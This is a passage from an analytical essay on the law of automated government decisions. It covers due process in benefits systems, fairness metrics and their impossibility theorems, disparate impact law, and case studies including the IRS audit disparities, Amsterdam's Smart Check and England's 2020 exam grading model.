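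TennCare's notices also did not mention that people who sent in missing papers within 90 days of losing coverage could get it back with no gap. Officials said that people would delay if they knew. The court found no credible evidence for that and held that the omission violated due process. However, the plaintiffs failed to show that a notice must explain why someone did not qualify under each of more than 40 categories.

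TennCare staff rejected some appeals before a hearing under a "valid factual dispute" policy. Federal rules allow a state to refuse a hearing when a person objects only to the law itself, for example because the legislature has abolished a program. TennCare went further when staff closed one mother's appeals without a hearing. She had said that she never received TennCare's letter and that her two children qualified like the rest of the family, so she was disputing how TennCare had applied the rules to her children. Software could count her appeals as received and closed on time, but someone had to understand her complaint to see that it required a hearing.

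Even deadlines may need updating after they are coded. The plaintiffs said that TennCare failed to rule on appeals within 90 days, which is about the easiest duty in the case to code. They lost on that point because the federal agency in charge had temporarily waived the deadline. A program that still enforced the 90 days would have been too strict until someone added the waiver.

### Secret scores and evidence

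A hearing is of little use to people who cannot see the evidence against them. In Idaho, assessors scored participants' abilities in a 20-page booklet and copied the totals by hand onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a participant's budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the questions but barred the booklet from appeal hearings, because its publisher feared losing sales if people copied it. Judge Winmill weighed the possible lost sales against the risk of error and found a due process violation. He noted that a court order limiting who could see the relevant pages would protect most of the publisher's interest. The ACLU of Idaho reports that another judge later reached a similar result on the manual for a possible replacement tool.

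Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by value-added scores, which estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. A contractor, the SAS Institute, calculated the scores with software that it treated as a trade secret. Education Week (2017) reports that neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. According to Courthouse News Service, the district had announced a goal of dismissing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

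In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural due process claim. The parties settled that October before a trial, so the court made no final finding that the district had broken the law. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

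*Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes the explanation the district in the case gave for not recalculating an individual teacher's score. It would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's result. Optimizers that allocate scarce resources can have the same problem. If Pennsylvania's prison department corrected one man's record and ran the batch again, other prisoners might move too. An agency using such a system needs a way to correct one person's decision without reopening everyone else's, such as holding places or money in reserve for successful appeals.

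### France's limit on self-learning systems

France's Conseil constitutionnel, which can review laws before they take effect, considered secrecy and machine learning together in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. The law under review allowed agencies to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. Challengers argued that agencies would give up their rule-making power to systems that wrote their own rules. The Conseil upheld the law, reasoning that it let agencies apply only rules and criteria that the people responsible had set in advance.

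It attached conditions. The agency must state in the decision that an algorithm produced it, and must explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If the agency cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone, so a score like Houston's could not be the sole basis for a decision. People must also be able to appeal to the agency, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

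Finally, the agency must understand the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the system handled their case. The Conseil concluded that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. An agency could still use machine learning by training a model on old cases, preventing it from changing further and approving that version, provided the agency could explain the results.

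A programmer can code the approval requirement by blocking decisions from any version that lacks an official's sign-off. Whether the agency can explain the approved version intelligibly is again a question of quality, and a very complex model may be too hard to explain even if it never changes.

### Does machine learning fit existing law?

American scholars disagree about how much the law has to change. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argues that automation undermines the procedures people rely on. When programmers misread a policy, they in effect make a new rule without the public notice and comment that rulemaking normally requires. The person affected then gets a hearing where nobody can explain the result. Citron cites, among other examples, Colorado's benefits system, where programmers put in more than 900 incorrect rules.

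Citron wants systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, hearing officers to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer, and agencies to test their software and open it to public scrutiny. She also sees a weakness in *Mathews*, under which hiring an expert to inspect the code will usually look too expensive for one person's claim, even though an error found in one case may affect thousands of others.

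Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can use machine learning within existing administrative law if they use it carefully. Officials still choose the objective and the limits, so the algorithm resembles a measuring instrument more than a new lawmaker. Machine learning may even do well under the *Mathews* test, because an agency can measure a model's error rate on cases the model has not seen and compare that with its staff's error rate. If the model makes fewer mistakes and costs less, two of the three factors support using it.

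The two sides are partly discussing different software. Citron's examples are mostly rule engines that encode the law incorrectly, while Coglianese and Lehr write about models that learn patterns from data. The court cases give each side some support. Winmill did not forbid Idaho's formula, and the Houston judge said that measuring employees' performance was not "inherently objectionable". But the argument from accuracy depends on testing, and Idaho had not tested how many budgets were too low.

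Even an accurate model's decisions also need to be explained. If a model is wrong in only 3 percent of cases, a woman who loses her care still needs to know which assumptions about her the decision relied on before she can show that it was wrong. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is therefore more convincing for choosing which restaurants to inspect, where nobody loses an entitlement, than for cutting a benefit. For benefit cuts, Citron's audit trail comes closer to what the Idaho and Tennessee courts required.

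### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Computer scientists have proposed a way to check secret software without publishing it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues aim at what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an agency fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. Their method has four main steps:

1. Before deciding any case, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule R. This works like a sealed envelope: outsiders cannot read the rule, and the agency cannot change it later without detection.
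2. For each person i, the program takes the data xᵢ and produces the result yᵢ. The agency publishes commitments to both.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement is yᵢ = R(xᵢ), with the same R for everyone.
4. The person receives the result and the means to open the commitment to her own data, so she can check that the agency used the right facts. A court or auditor can order the agency to reveal R.

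If a decision includes a lottery, the agency also has to commit to a source of random numbers that it cannot manipulate.

This would stop an agency from secretly using a harsher rule for people it dislikes, or from changing a rule after seeing who benefits. It would have helped less in Houston. A teacher could have verified that the contractor ran the promised program, but she could not have checked for mistakes in the data about other teachers and their pupils, which also affected her score.

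The proof also does not show that the rule is lawful. The officials running Robodebt could have committed to income averaging in advance and then proved that they had calculated every false debt the same way. The proof does not show that the data are true, that a notice reached someone, or that an official listened. Kroll and colleagues accept that regularity alone does not make a rule fair, and they propose building in other properties that an outsider can verify. An official who overrides the rule for a good reason takes the case outside the proof, so the agency has to record and justify that decision separately.

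### When do the safeguards apply?

Britain has given people new procedural rights against some automated decisions. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The article took effect on February 5, 2026, and covers significant decisions that a computer makes alone using personal data. People subject to these decisions have a right to information about them, and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

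A programmer can turn each right into a required step, such as a letter, a form for objections and a referral to an official. But Article 22C does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even when the software strongly influenced the result. An official who signs whatever appears on the screen should not count as meaningfully involved. One who reads the file for five minutes and then accepts the score is a harder case, and if that official counts, the applicant does not have these rights.

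Huq argues that an older duty, which requires officials to find out enough before they decide, can fill part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a minister ordered a council to go ahead with a school reform because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time without the teachers' help. The House of Lords held that he had not found out enough to justify the order. Huq would apply the same duty to officials who rely on software. They would have to ask whether the facts are right, and also whether the system is reliable and suits the decision.

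The duty would cover the cases Article 22C leaves out, but it is a weak protection. Courts normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq believes this test can become more demanding in practice when an official relies heavily on a system. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is enough and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk.

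Some duties apply more broadly in France. According to the Défenseur des droits (2025), the country's public rights watchdog, France's administrative code imposes obligations whenever an agency uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision. An agency cannot avoid these obligations by adding an official at the end of the process.

Australia has not yet decided what will trigger its rules on automated decision-making. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the federal government's work on regulation, which continues in 2026, three years after the Robodebt inquiry called for reform. The wording will matter for the aged care tool, whose funding levels assessors cannot change. If the new framework covered only decisions made without human involvement, the department could argue that it doesn't apply to the tool because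 an assessor visits.

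## Can fairness be a constraint?

When an agency treats one group worse than others, this usually becomes visible only when someone compares many cases. One person's file will rarely show it, although she can often use that file to prove that she never received a notice. Computer scientists therefore write fairness as a limit on group rates, which makes it an average constraint. They have proposed several such limits, and in most real cases no system can meet them all. US law also restricts the use of race to meet any of them.

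Amsterdam adjusted a welfare model to remove one bias and found another when it tried the model on real applicants. In US tax audits, a large racial gap came mostly from what the IRS chose to look for. Both governments used scoring models rather than an optimizer like New York's.

### Three measures of fairness

Suppose the invented housing agency investigates some of its claimants for overpayments. A model gives each person a score s, the estimated chance that the agency has overpaid them. Let Y equal 1 if it really has, and d equal 1 if it investigates. For two groups, A and B, the most common measures are:

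Equal selection rates: P(d = 1 | A) = P(d = 1 | B)

Equal error rates: P(d = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(d = 1 | Y = 0, B), and P(d = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(d = 0 | Y = 1, B)

Calibration: P(Y = 1 | s, A) = P(Y = 1 | s, B) = s, for every score s

P(d = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the agency investigates. Equal error rates mean that correctly paid people have the same chance of being investigated in both groups, and that overpaid people have the same chance of being missed. Calibration means that, in each group, the agency has overpaid 60 percent of the people with a score of 60 percent.

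Now suppose the agency has overpaid 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The model gives everyone a score of either 60 or 10 percent, and the agency investigates everyone who scores 60.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 400 | 200 |
| Score of 60 percent (investigated) | 600 | 200 |
| Overpaid among those investigated | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
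| Correctly paid but investigated | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Overpaid but missed | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The score is calibrated, but the agency investigates group A three times as often, and an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to face an investigation.

The agency could equalize the selection rates by investigating 400 people in each group. It would drop 200 people in group A, each with a 60 percent risk, and add 200 in group B, each with a 10 percent risk. With the same 800 investigations it would find 380 overpayments instead of 480, and the error rates would still differ. It could instead match the rate of needless investigations between the groups by investigating only 150 people in group A, 60 of whom would be innocent. But it would miss 310 of the 400 overpayments in that group, or 78 percent, compared with 40 percent in group B.

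Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable. They compare average scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Let p be the share of a group that the agency has overpaid, x the average score of its correctly paid members and y the average score of its overpaid members. If the score is calibrated, the scores in the group add up to the number of overpaid people, so:

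(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same too, so p must also be the same. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 0 and y = 1. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have equal rates of overpayment or the model never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those two cases. The result applies to human decision-makers as well.

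Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. If v is the share of investigated people whom the agency has overpaid, and m is the share of overpaid people it misses, then:

rate of needless investigations = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

The rate of needless investigations is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 40 percent for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10 percent for group B. Even if v and m were equal across the groups, the different values of p would produce different rates.

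These proofs explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the score labeled Black defendants risky more than twice as often as white defendants. The score's defenders answered that it was calibrated. Both claims were true because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

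### What fairness constraints cost in a bail study

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used the Broward County data to measure what each constraint would cost. They wrote the decision to detain a defendant before trial as an optimization problem:

maximize E[Y · d − c · d] subject to a fairness constraint

Here Y equals 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, d equals 1 if the court detains them, and c is the number of violent crimes a detention must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. If c is 0.2, detention is worthwhile only for defendants whose risk is above 20 percent. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule applies the same threshold to everyone.

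The researchers proved that with a constraint on detention or error rates, the best rule generally needs a different risk threshold for each race. In one of their illustrations, a court detains white defendants at a risk of 10 percent and Black defendants at 20 percent, so it would detain a defendant with a 15 percent risk only if that defendant were white.

They tested the rules on the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants, using their own risk model, which left out race. Every rule detained 30 percent of defendants. The table compares each constrained rule with the single threshold.

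| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal rates of needless detention | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold had a drawback too, since it detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, the rates were 32 percent for Black defendants and 14 percent for white ones.

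These figures come from one county and one detention rate, so the tradeoff could be different in other counties or at other rates. They also count arrests rather than crimes. If the police were more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the data would overstate the risk posed by Black defendants, and the study would overstate what is lost by treating the groups alike.

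Requiring calibration would have changed little in this study, since the scores were already calibrated. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey, explains that calibration often holds by default when the data contain enough features that predict a person's group. Calibration is also weak protection against discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In their example, 20 percent of each race will reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. The official sorts Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent but ignores the details of white defendants' records and scores them all at 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, but the court detains only Black defendants, those scored at 40 percent.

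### US law on correcting for race

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more without adequate justification. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially unequal result alone does not violate the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which covers only intentional discrimination.

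The most efficient way to satisfy the fairness constraint is to set separate thresholds for Black and white defendants, but this is also the way most likely to be unlawful, because it is disparate treatment on its face. The government may classify people by race only if it has a compelling reason and uses race no more than necessary. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied that test strictly and struck down admissions programs that considered applicants' race. The case concerned universities, but a court would very probably reject race-specific bail thresholds on the same reasoning.

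The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or using different cutoffs for different races. Some computer scientists have proposed replacing each person's score with their rank within their own racial group, so that one threshold selects an equal share of each group. Under the Act, employers cannot do this with employment tests.

An agency can use race data in less direct ways. It can compare results by race after the fact, which changes nobody's decision. It can also use race data during development to choose among models that ignore race when they score a person. The law on this second use is less clear. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion test because too few Black candidates had passed. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design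 it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. This suggests an agency is safer choosing a fairer model before deployment than changing results afterwards.

Disparate impact law comes closest to a numerical limit. Under 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, a group's selection rate was a warning sign if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Connecticut's test for promoting state employees to supervisor failed this check because 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 percent of white candidates, a ratio of 68 percent. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates and argued that the final result was fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected that defense because the statute protects individuals, and the Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance at promotion. Connecticut's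 process would have satisfied an optimizer's constraint on final selection rates.

A ratio below four-fifths did not settle a case either. The employer could still show that the job required the test, and the candidates could then point to a less harmful alternative. A programmer who codes the guideline as a hard constraint removes both steps.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

For decades, federal departments also used Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to apply disparate impact rules to recipients of federal money, such as state benefit agencies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its rules that December, with immediate effect. It argued that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination and, citing *Loper Bright*, that an agency may not extend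 a statute beyond its best meaning. It also argued that the threat of liability pushes agencies to monitor race and then balance their results by race, which the Constitution forbids.

The Commerce Department followed in April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), and the Department of Transportation in June (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). These repeals matter more because, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, only the federal government, not private people, could bring cases under the rules (National Law Review). But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate impact provisions that Congress wrote into employment law still stand.

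The department's argument about racial balancing is somewhat persuasive against a constraint that fixes group rates, because the bail study showed that meeting such a constraint can require treating people differently by race. The argument is less persuasive against the old rules as a whole, because a state that found a disparity could often respond by fixing a bad data source or dropping an unnecessary condition, neither of which involves classifying anyone by race.

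### Discrimination in context in Europe

European Union law also separates direct from indirect discrimination, and allows an agency to justify a neutral practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that no existing fairness measure can capture this test. Courts decide case by case which groups to compare, what evidence to admit and what counts as a justification. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality" and describes it as a strength of the law, although the approach gives programmers no fixed number to code.

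Suppose a city's software refuses parking permits to 12 percent of women and 8 percent of men. To rule on whether this is discrimination, a court has to decide whether to compare all applicants or only those in the same district, whether a gap of four percentage points is serious, and whether the rule that causes it is necessary. Anyone who wrote a constraint capping the gap at five points would be deciding all of these questions in advance.

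One reply is that courts and agencies still need consistent evidence. Wachter and her coauthors accept this and propose a standard statistic. It compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals, among people who are alike in relevant ways. A judge would consider this statistic but still make the decision.

The legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth reply differently in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that some biased software discriminates directly, for example when it relies on a feature so closely tied to a protected trait that using one amounts to using the other. European law allows far fewer justifications for direct discrimination than for indirect discrimination, so the context matters less. Once someone has identified such a feature, a programmer can code a ban on it as an action rule.

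### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check after the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits had caused a national scandal over such systems. The software scored applications for social assistance, and an employee looked into those it flagged. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained the model on past cases, the model used 15 data points, and staff had tested it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

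Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and its results through a public records request. According to their summary, published by the Pulitzer Center, city officials followed the recommended practices for responsible AI and spent heavily on the project. The city revised the first version after it gave biased results in testing, then tried the new version on live applications in 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in this pilot, including one against women, and that the city dropped the system.

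In *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the technology commentator Mark says the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others.

An invented example shows how such a correction can move a bias. Take 400 applicants who have done nothing wrong, 100 in each group:

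| | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch men | 10 | 10 |
| Dutch women | 10 | 20 |
| Migrant men | 30 | 10 |
| Migrant women | 10 | 20 |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 20 percent of migrants and 10 percent of Dutch applicants. Afterwards it wrongly flags 15 percent of each, which meets a constraint on nationality, but the rate for women has risen from 10 to 20 percent. The city could add a constraint on sex, then one on age and one on each combination of traits, but each addition narrows the permitted set and leaves fewer people in each group to measure. If a group contains only 50 innocent applicants and the true error rate is 10 percent, chance will often produce a measured rate from 6 to 14 percent.

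A constraint that holds on old cases may also fail on new ones, because new applicants may differ from the people staff chose to investigate in the past. Amsterdam caught the problem in a pilot before relying on its model, whereas Michigan did not catch the problems with its fraud software before relying on it. Amsterdam's pilot also showed that Smart Check was ineffective, so the city lost little by dropping it. An agency with an accurate but biased model would face a harder choice.

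### Racial disparity in US tax audits

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though it does not know taxpayers' race and most of its audits of low-income workers begin automatically. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

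The researchers had to estimate race from each person's name and neighborhood. They calculated the gap in two ways. For the low figure, they counted each audit partly toward each group, in proportion to the estimated probability that the taxpayer was Black. For the high figure, they measured how fast audit rates rose with that probability. They showed that under certain conditions the true gap lies between the two figures, and checked those conditions against 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that included race.

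Most of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers with low or moderate incomes. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* divides the gap into three parts. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, which explains 14 percent. Higher audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants explain 78 percent, and differences among people who don't claim the credit explain the remaining 8 percent.

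At each level of unpaid tax, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, so the amount they owed does not fully explain the difference. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of it to the objective of the main selection program, which targeted excess credits rather than total underpaid tax. Suppose one worker wrongly claims a child and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of his business income and underpays by $15,000 in total, including $3,000 in excess credits. A program that targets excess credits ranks the first worker higher, although the second owes three times as much.

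To test the effect, the researchers used nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random, so they knew what each claimant owed. They simulated different objectives while keeping the share of claimants audited at 1.45 percent.

| How the program selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
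| Largest true excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective to predicted unpaid tax reversed the gap without any fairness constraint or any use of race. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Under the new objective, the IRS would audit other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Someone who defines fairness as equal selection rates would object to both objectives, but someone who thinks audits should target the most unpaid tax would accept the new one.

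Poor predictions added to the gap. If the IRS had known each taxpayer's excess credits exactly, the difference in audit rates would have been about 1.1 percentage points instead of almost 2. The IRS uses birth records to check who may claim a child, and those records more often lack the father's name for children on Black taxpayers' returns. GAO also found in 2024 that the IRS counts an audit as having found an error when the taxpayer does not answer its letters, and that it uses past results to plan new audits. Black taxpayers are less likely to answer, so the agency may learn to select people who do not reply instead of people who owe money.

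The IRS had a practical reason for its objective. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost it about $370, against $23 for others, because such audits take more time and skill. Selecting by unpaid tax would raise the share of these expensive audits from 3 to 93 percent. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but with a fixed number of trained examiners, the agency would have to audit fewer people.

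### What the IRS has changed

The IRS accepted the main findings in 2023. In a September letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) promised fewer mail audits of credits, said it had changed how its risk score uses information about where children live, and announced pilots of two other ways to select returns. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the agency's main division for these audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down 53 percent from 183,607 the year before. A new scoring model had largely replaced the old one. One pilot, which began in August 2024, selects claimants by their business expenses and so tests the kind of change Elzayn and colleagues had proposed.

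Halving the number of audits reduces the harm but does not make selection more even. If the 2014 rates fell by 53 percent for everyone, the IRS would audit 1.41 percent of Black claimants and 0.49 percent of others. The gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to less than 1, but Black claimants would still face nearly three times the risk of an audit. Only the new scoring and the pilots could change that ratio. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes the new scoring as promising but says the advisory group lacked the data to judge its effect.

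TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Since then it has lost thousands of auditors, and CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. The staff losses probably make it harder to move toward business audits, which need experienced auditors. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still fall mainly on people at the two ends of the income scale.

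### Which duties a number can serve

A numerical constraint suits a duty that is itself about a rate. In August 2022, the Treasury Secretary told the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households with incomes below $400,000. The agency chose 2018 as its base year, so the limit can be written as:

(audited returns below $400,000) / (all returns below $400,000) ≤ the same ratio for 2018

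This is an average constraint, and income is not a protected trait, so an optimizer could enforce it without the legal problems that a constraint on race would raise. Even so, TIGTA found in 2025 that the IRS had still not settled how to calculate the rate.

A narrow ban on using race to decide a case is also easy to code by removing race from the data. The IRS had done this and its audits still showed a racial disparity, so removing race guarantees little about results. The selection program was probably still lawful, because Title VI does not cover federal agencies' own programs and the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination. TIGTA concluded that the disparity compromised the fair and equitable treatment that a 1998 law expects of IRS employees, but that standard is not numerical.

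Group rates work best as an alarm for disparate impact. An agency can calculate the rates every month and require an official to investigate when one group's rate falls below a set fraction of another's. The official can then look for a faulty record or an objective that nobody has reconsidered. If the agency instead constrains the program to keep the rates equal, the program may meet the target by dropping high-risk people from one group and adding low-risk people from another, as in the housing example, without correcting the faulty record.

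A group rate cannot show whether an official intended to discriminate, and it cannot rebut a claim like that of the Connecticut candidates, whom the state had excluded individually. It also cannot show whether a disparity is justified. A judge applying a disparate impact rule to the IRS would have to ask whether the low cost of auditing credits by mail was a good enough reason to audit Black workers three times as often, when choosing audits by another objective would have found more unpaid tax.

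## Can a system meet every written limit and still fail?

Sometimes the fault lies in the goal or the rule itself. The racial gap in US tax audits came mostly from what the IRS had chosen to look for, so correcting the code would not have closed it. In 2020, England's exam regulator kept national results fairly steady, but many students received grades that their own work did not explain. Dutch officials and judges applied a benefits law so strictly that a family could lose a whole year's childcare benefit over a small shortfall. In Boston, a school timetable met its designers' stated goals, but the city dropped it after parents protested. Only Boston used an optimizer. England used a statistical model, and the Dutch losses came mainly from a legal rule, although a scoring model helped choose whom officials checked.

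### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government canceled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. Students still needed grades, especially for A levels, the exams that 18-year-olds take to get into university. The law requires the exam regulator, Ofqual, to make sure that grades reliably indicate what a student knows and represent a consistent standard from year to year. The education secretary also wanted grades to follow a similar pattern to those in other years, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

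Using teachers' grades alone would have broken that pattern. The share of grades at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, although every year some students do worse than that.

Ofqual's model predicted the results of each school separately:

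1. Teachers gave every student a grade in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest.
2. The model took the grades that the school's earlier students had earned in that subject.
3. It adjusted those shares if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in the exams they took at 16.
4. It assigned the resulting grades in rank order.
5. Exam boards set the final grade boundaries nationally, to keep the country's totals close to those of earlier years.

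The second and third steps amount to:

Pₖ = cₖ + r(qₖ − pₖ)

Here Pₖ is the predicted share of grade k at the school and cₖ is its share in past years. The share expected from exam results at 16 is qₖ for this year's students and pₖ for those in past years, and r is the fraction of this year's students whose results at 16 are on record.

Suppose a small school enters 20 students for physics, all with earlier results on record, so r is 1.

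| Grade | Past share | Adjustment | Predicted share | Grades available | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 10% | +5 | 15% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 25% | +5 | 30% | 6 | 7 |
| C | 35% | 0 | 35% | 7 | 6 |
| D | 20% | −5 | 15% | 3 | 2 |
| E | 10% | −5 | 5% | 1 | 0 |

Leaving aside the national adjustment, nine of the 20 students receive a lower grade than their teachers gave them. The best student drops from A* to A because nobody at the school has recently earned an A*. Her own results at 16 count only as part of the class average, so even a perfect record would barely help her. The weakest student gets an E because the formula predicts one.

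The model gave teachers' grades more weight when a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past entries, and students in the smallest classes kept the grades their teachers gave them. Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for this, because no model can reliably predict the results of a handful of students. But teachers' grades tended to be generous, so a student in a class of four had an advantage over an equally able student in a class of 30. Private schools had more of these small classes.

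On August 13, about 39 percent of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had proposed, most of them by one grade. The national distribution of grades stayed roughly the same, with the share at A or above up by 2.4 percentage points. Ofqual found no evidence of bias between demographic groups, so the model also passed a check on group averages.

Many of the 39 percent would have missed their predicted grade in a real exam, so the figure is not an error rate. But the model could only infer which students would fall short from their rank and their school's past results, whereas an exam would have shown it directly. When Ofqual tested the approach on 2019 data, predictions came within one grade for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That accuracy is enough to keep national totals steady, but a one-grade error can decide whether a student gets a university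 place.

The national pattern was an average constraint, and it covered only the part of Ofqual's duty that concerns a consistent standard. The duty to give a reliable indication of what a student knows applies to each student. Ofqual could have added a rule that an examiner must look at a student's work before that student's grade can be lowered. But examiners would then have had to review more than 250,000 A-level grades in a few weeks, with no common test to compare them on.

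After students protested, the authorities decided on August 17 to award the teachers' grades, according to a notice on the withdrawn *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students finally received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. This protected individuals by giving up the national limit. The share of A* grades was bound to be about 13.9 percent or more, so universities could learn less from an A* awarded in 2020 than from one awarded in 2019.

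### The Dutch rule of all or nothing

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost and pay the rest themselves. For years, the tax authority demanded the whole benefit back if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share. The country's highest court for such cases, part of the Council of State, approved this "all-or-nothing" reading in 2011. After another ruling in December 2012, the finance ministry decided not to limit repayments to the amount the parent had failed to pay.

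Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 90 percent, or €10,800. The mother should pay the other €1,200 but can prove only €1,000. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she must repay the full €10,800 because of a €200 gap. A proportional rule might instead count the €11,800 in costs she can prove (the benefit plus her own €1,000). She would then be entitled to 90 percent of that, or €10,620, and would repay €180.

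A programmer could have coded the harsh Dutch rule in one line, and the code would have matched the law as the highest court then understood it. A careful comparison with the law would therefore have shown no error. The same check could have revealed the problem with Robodebt, which used a calculation that its statute did not support.

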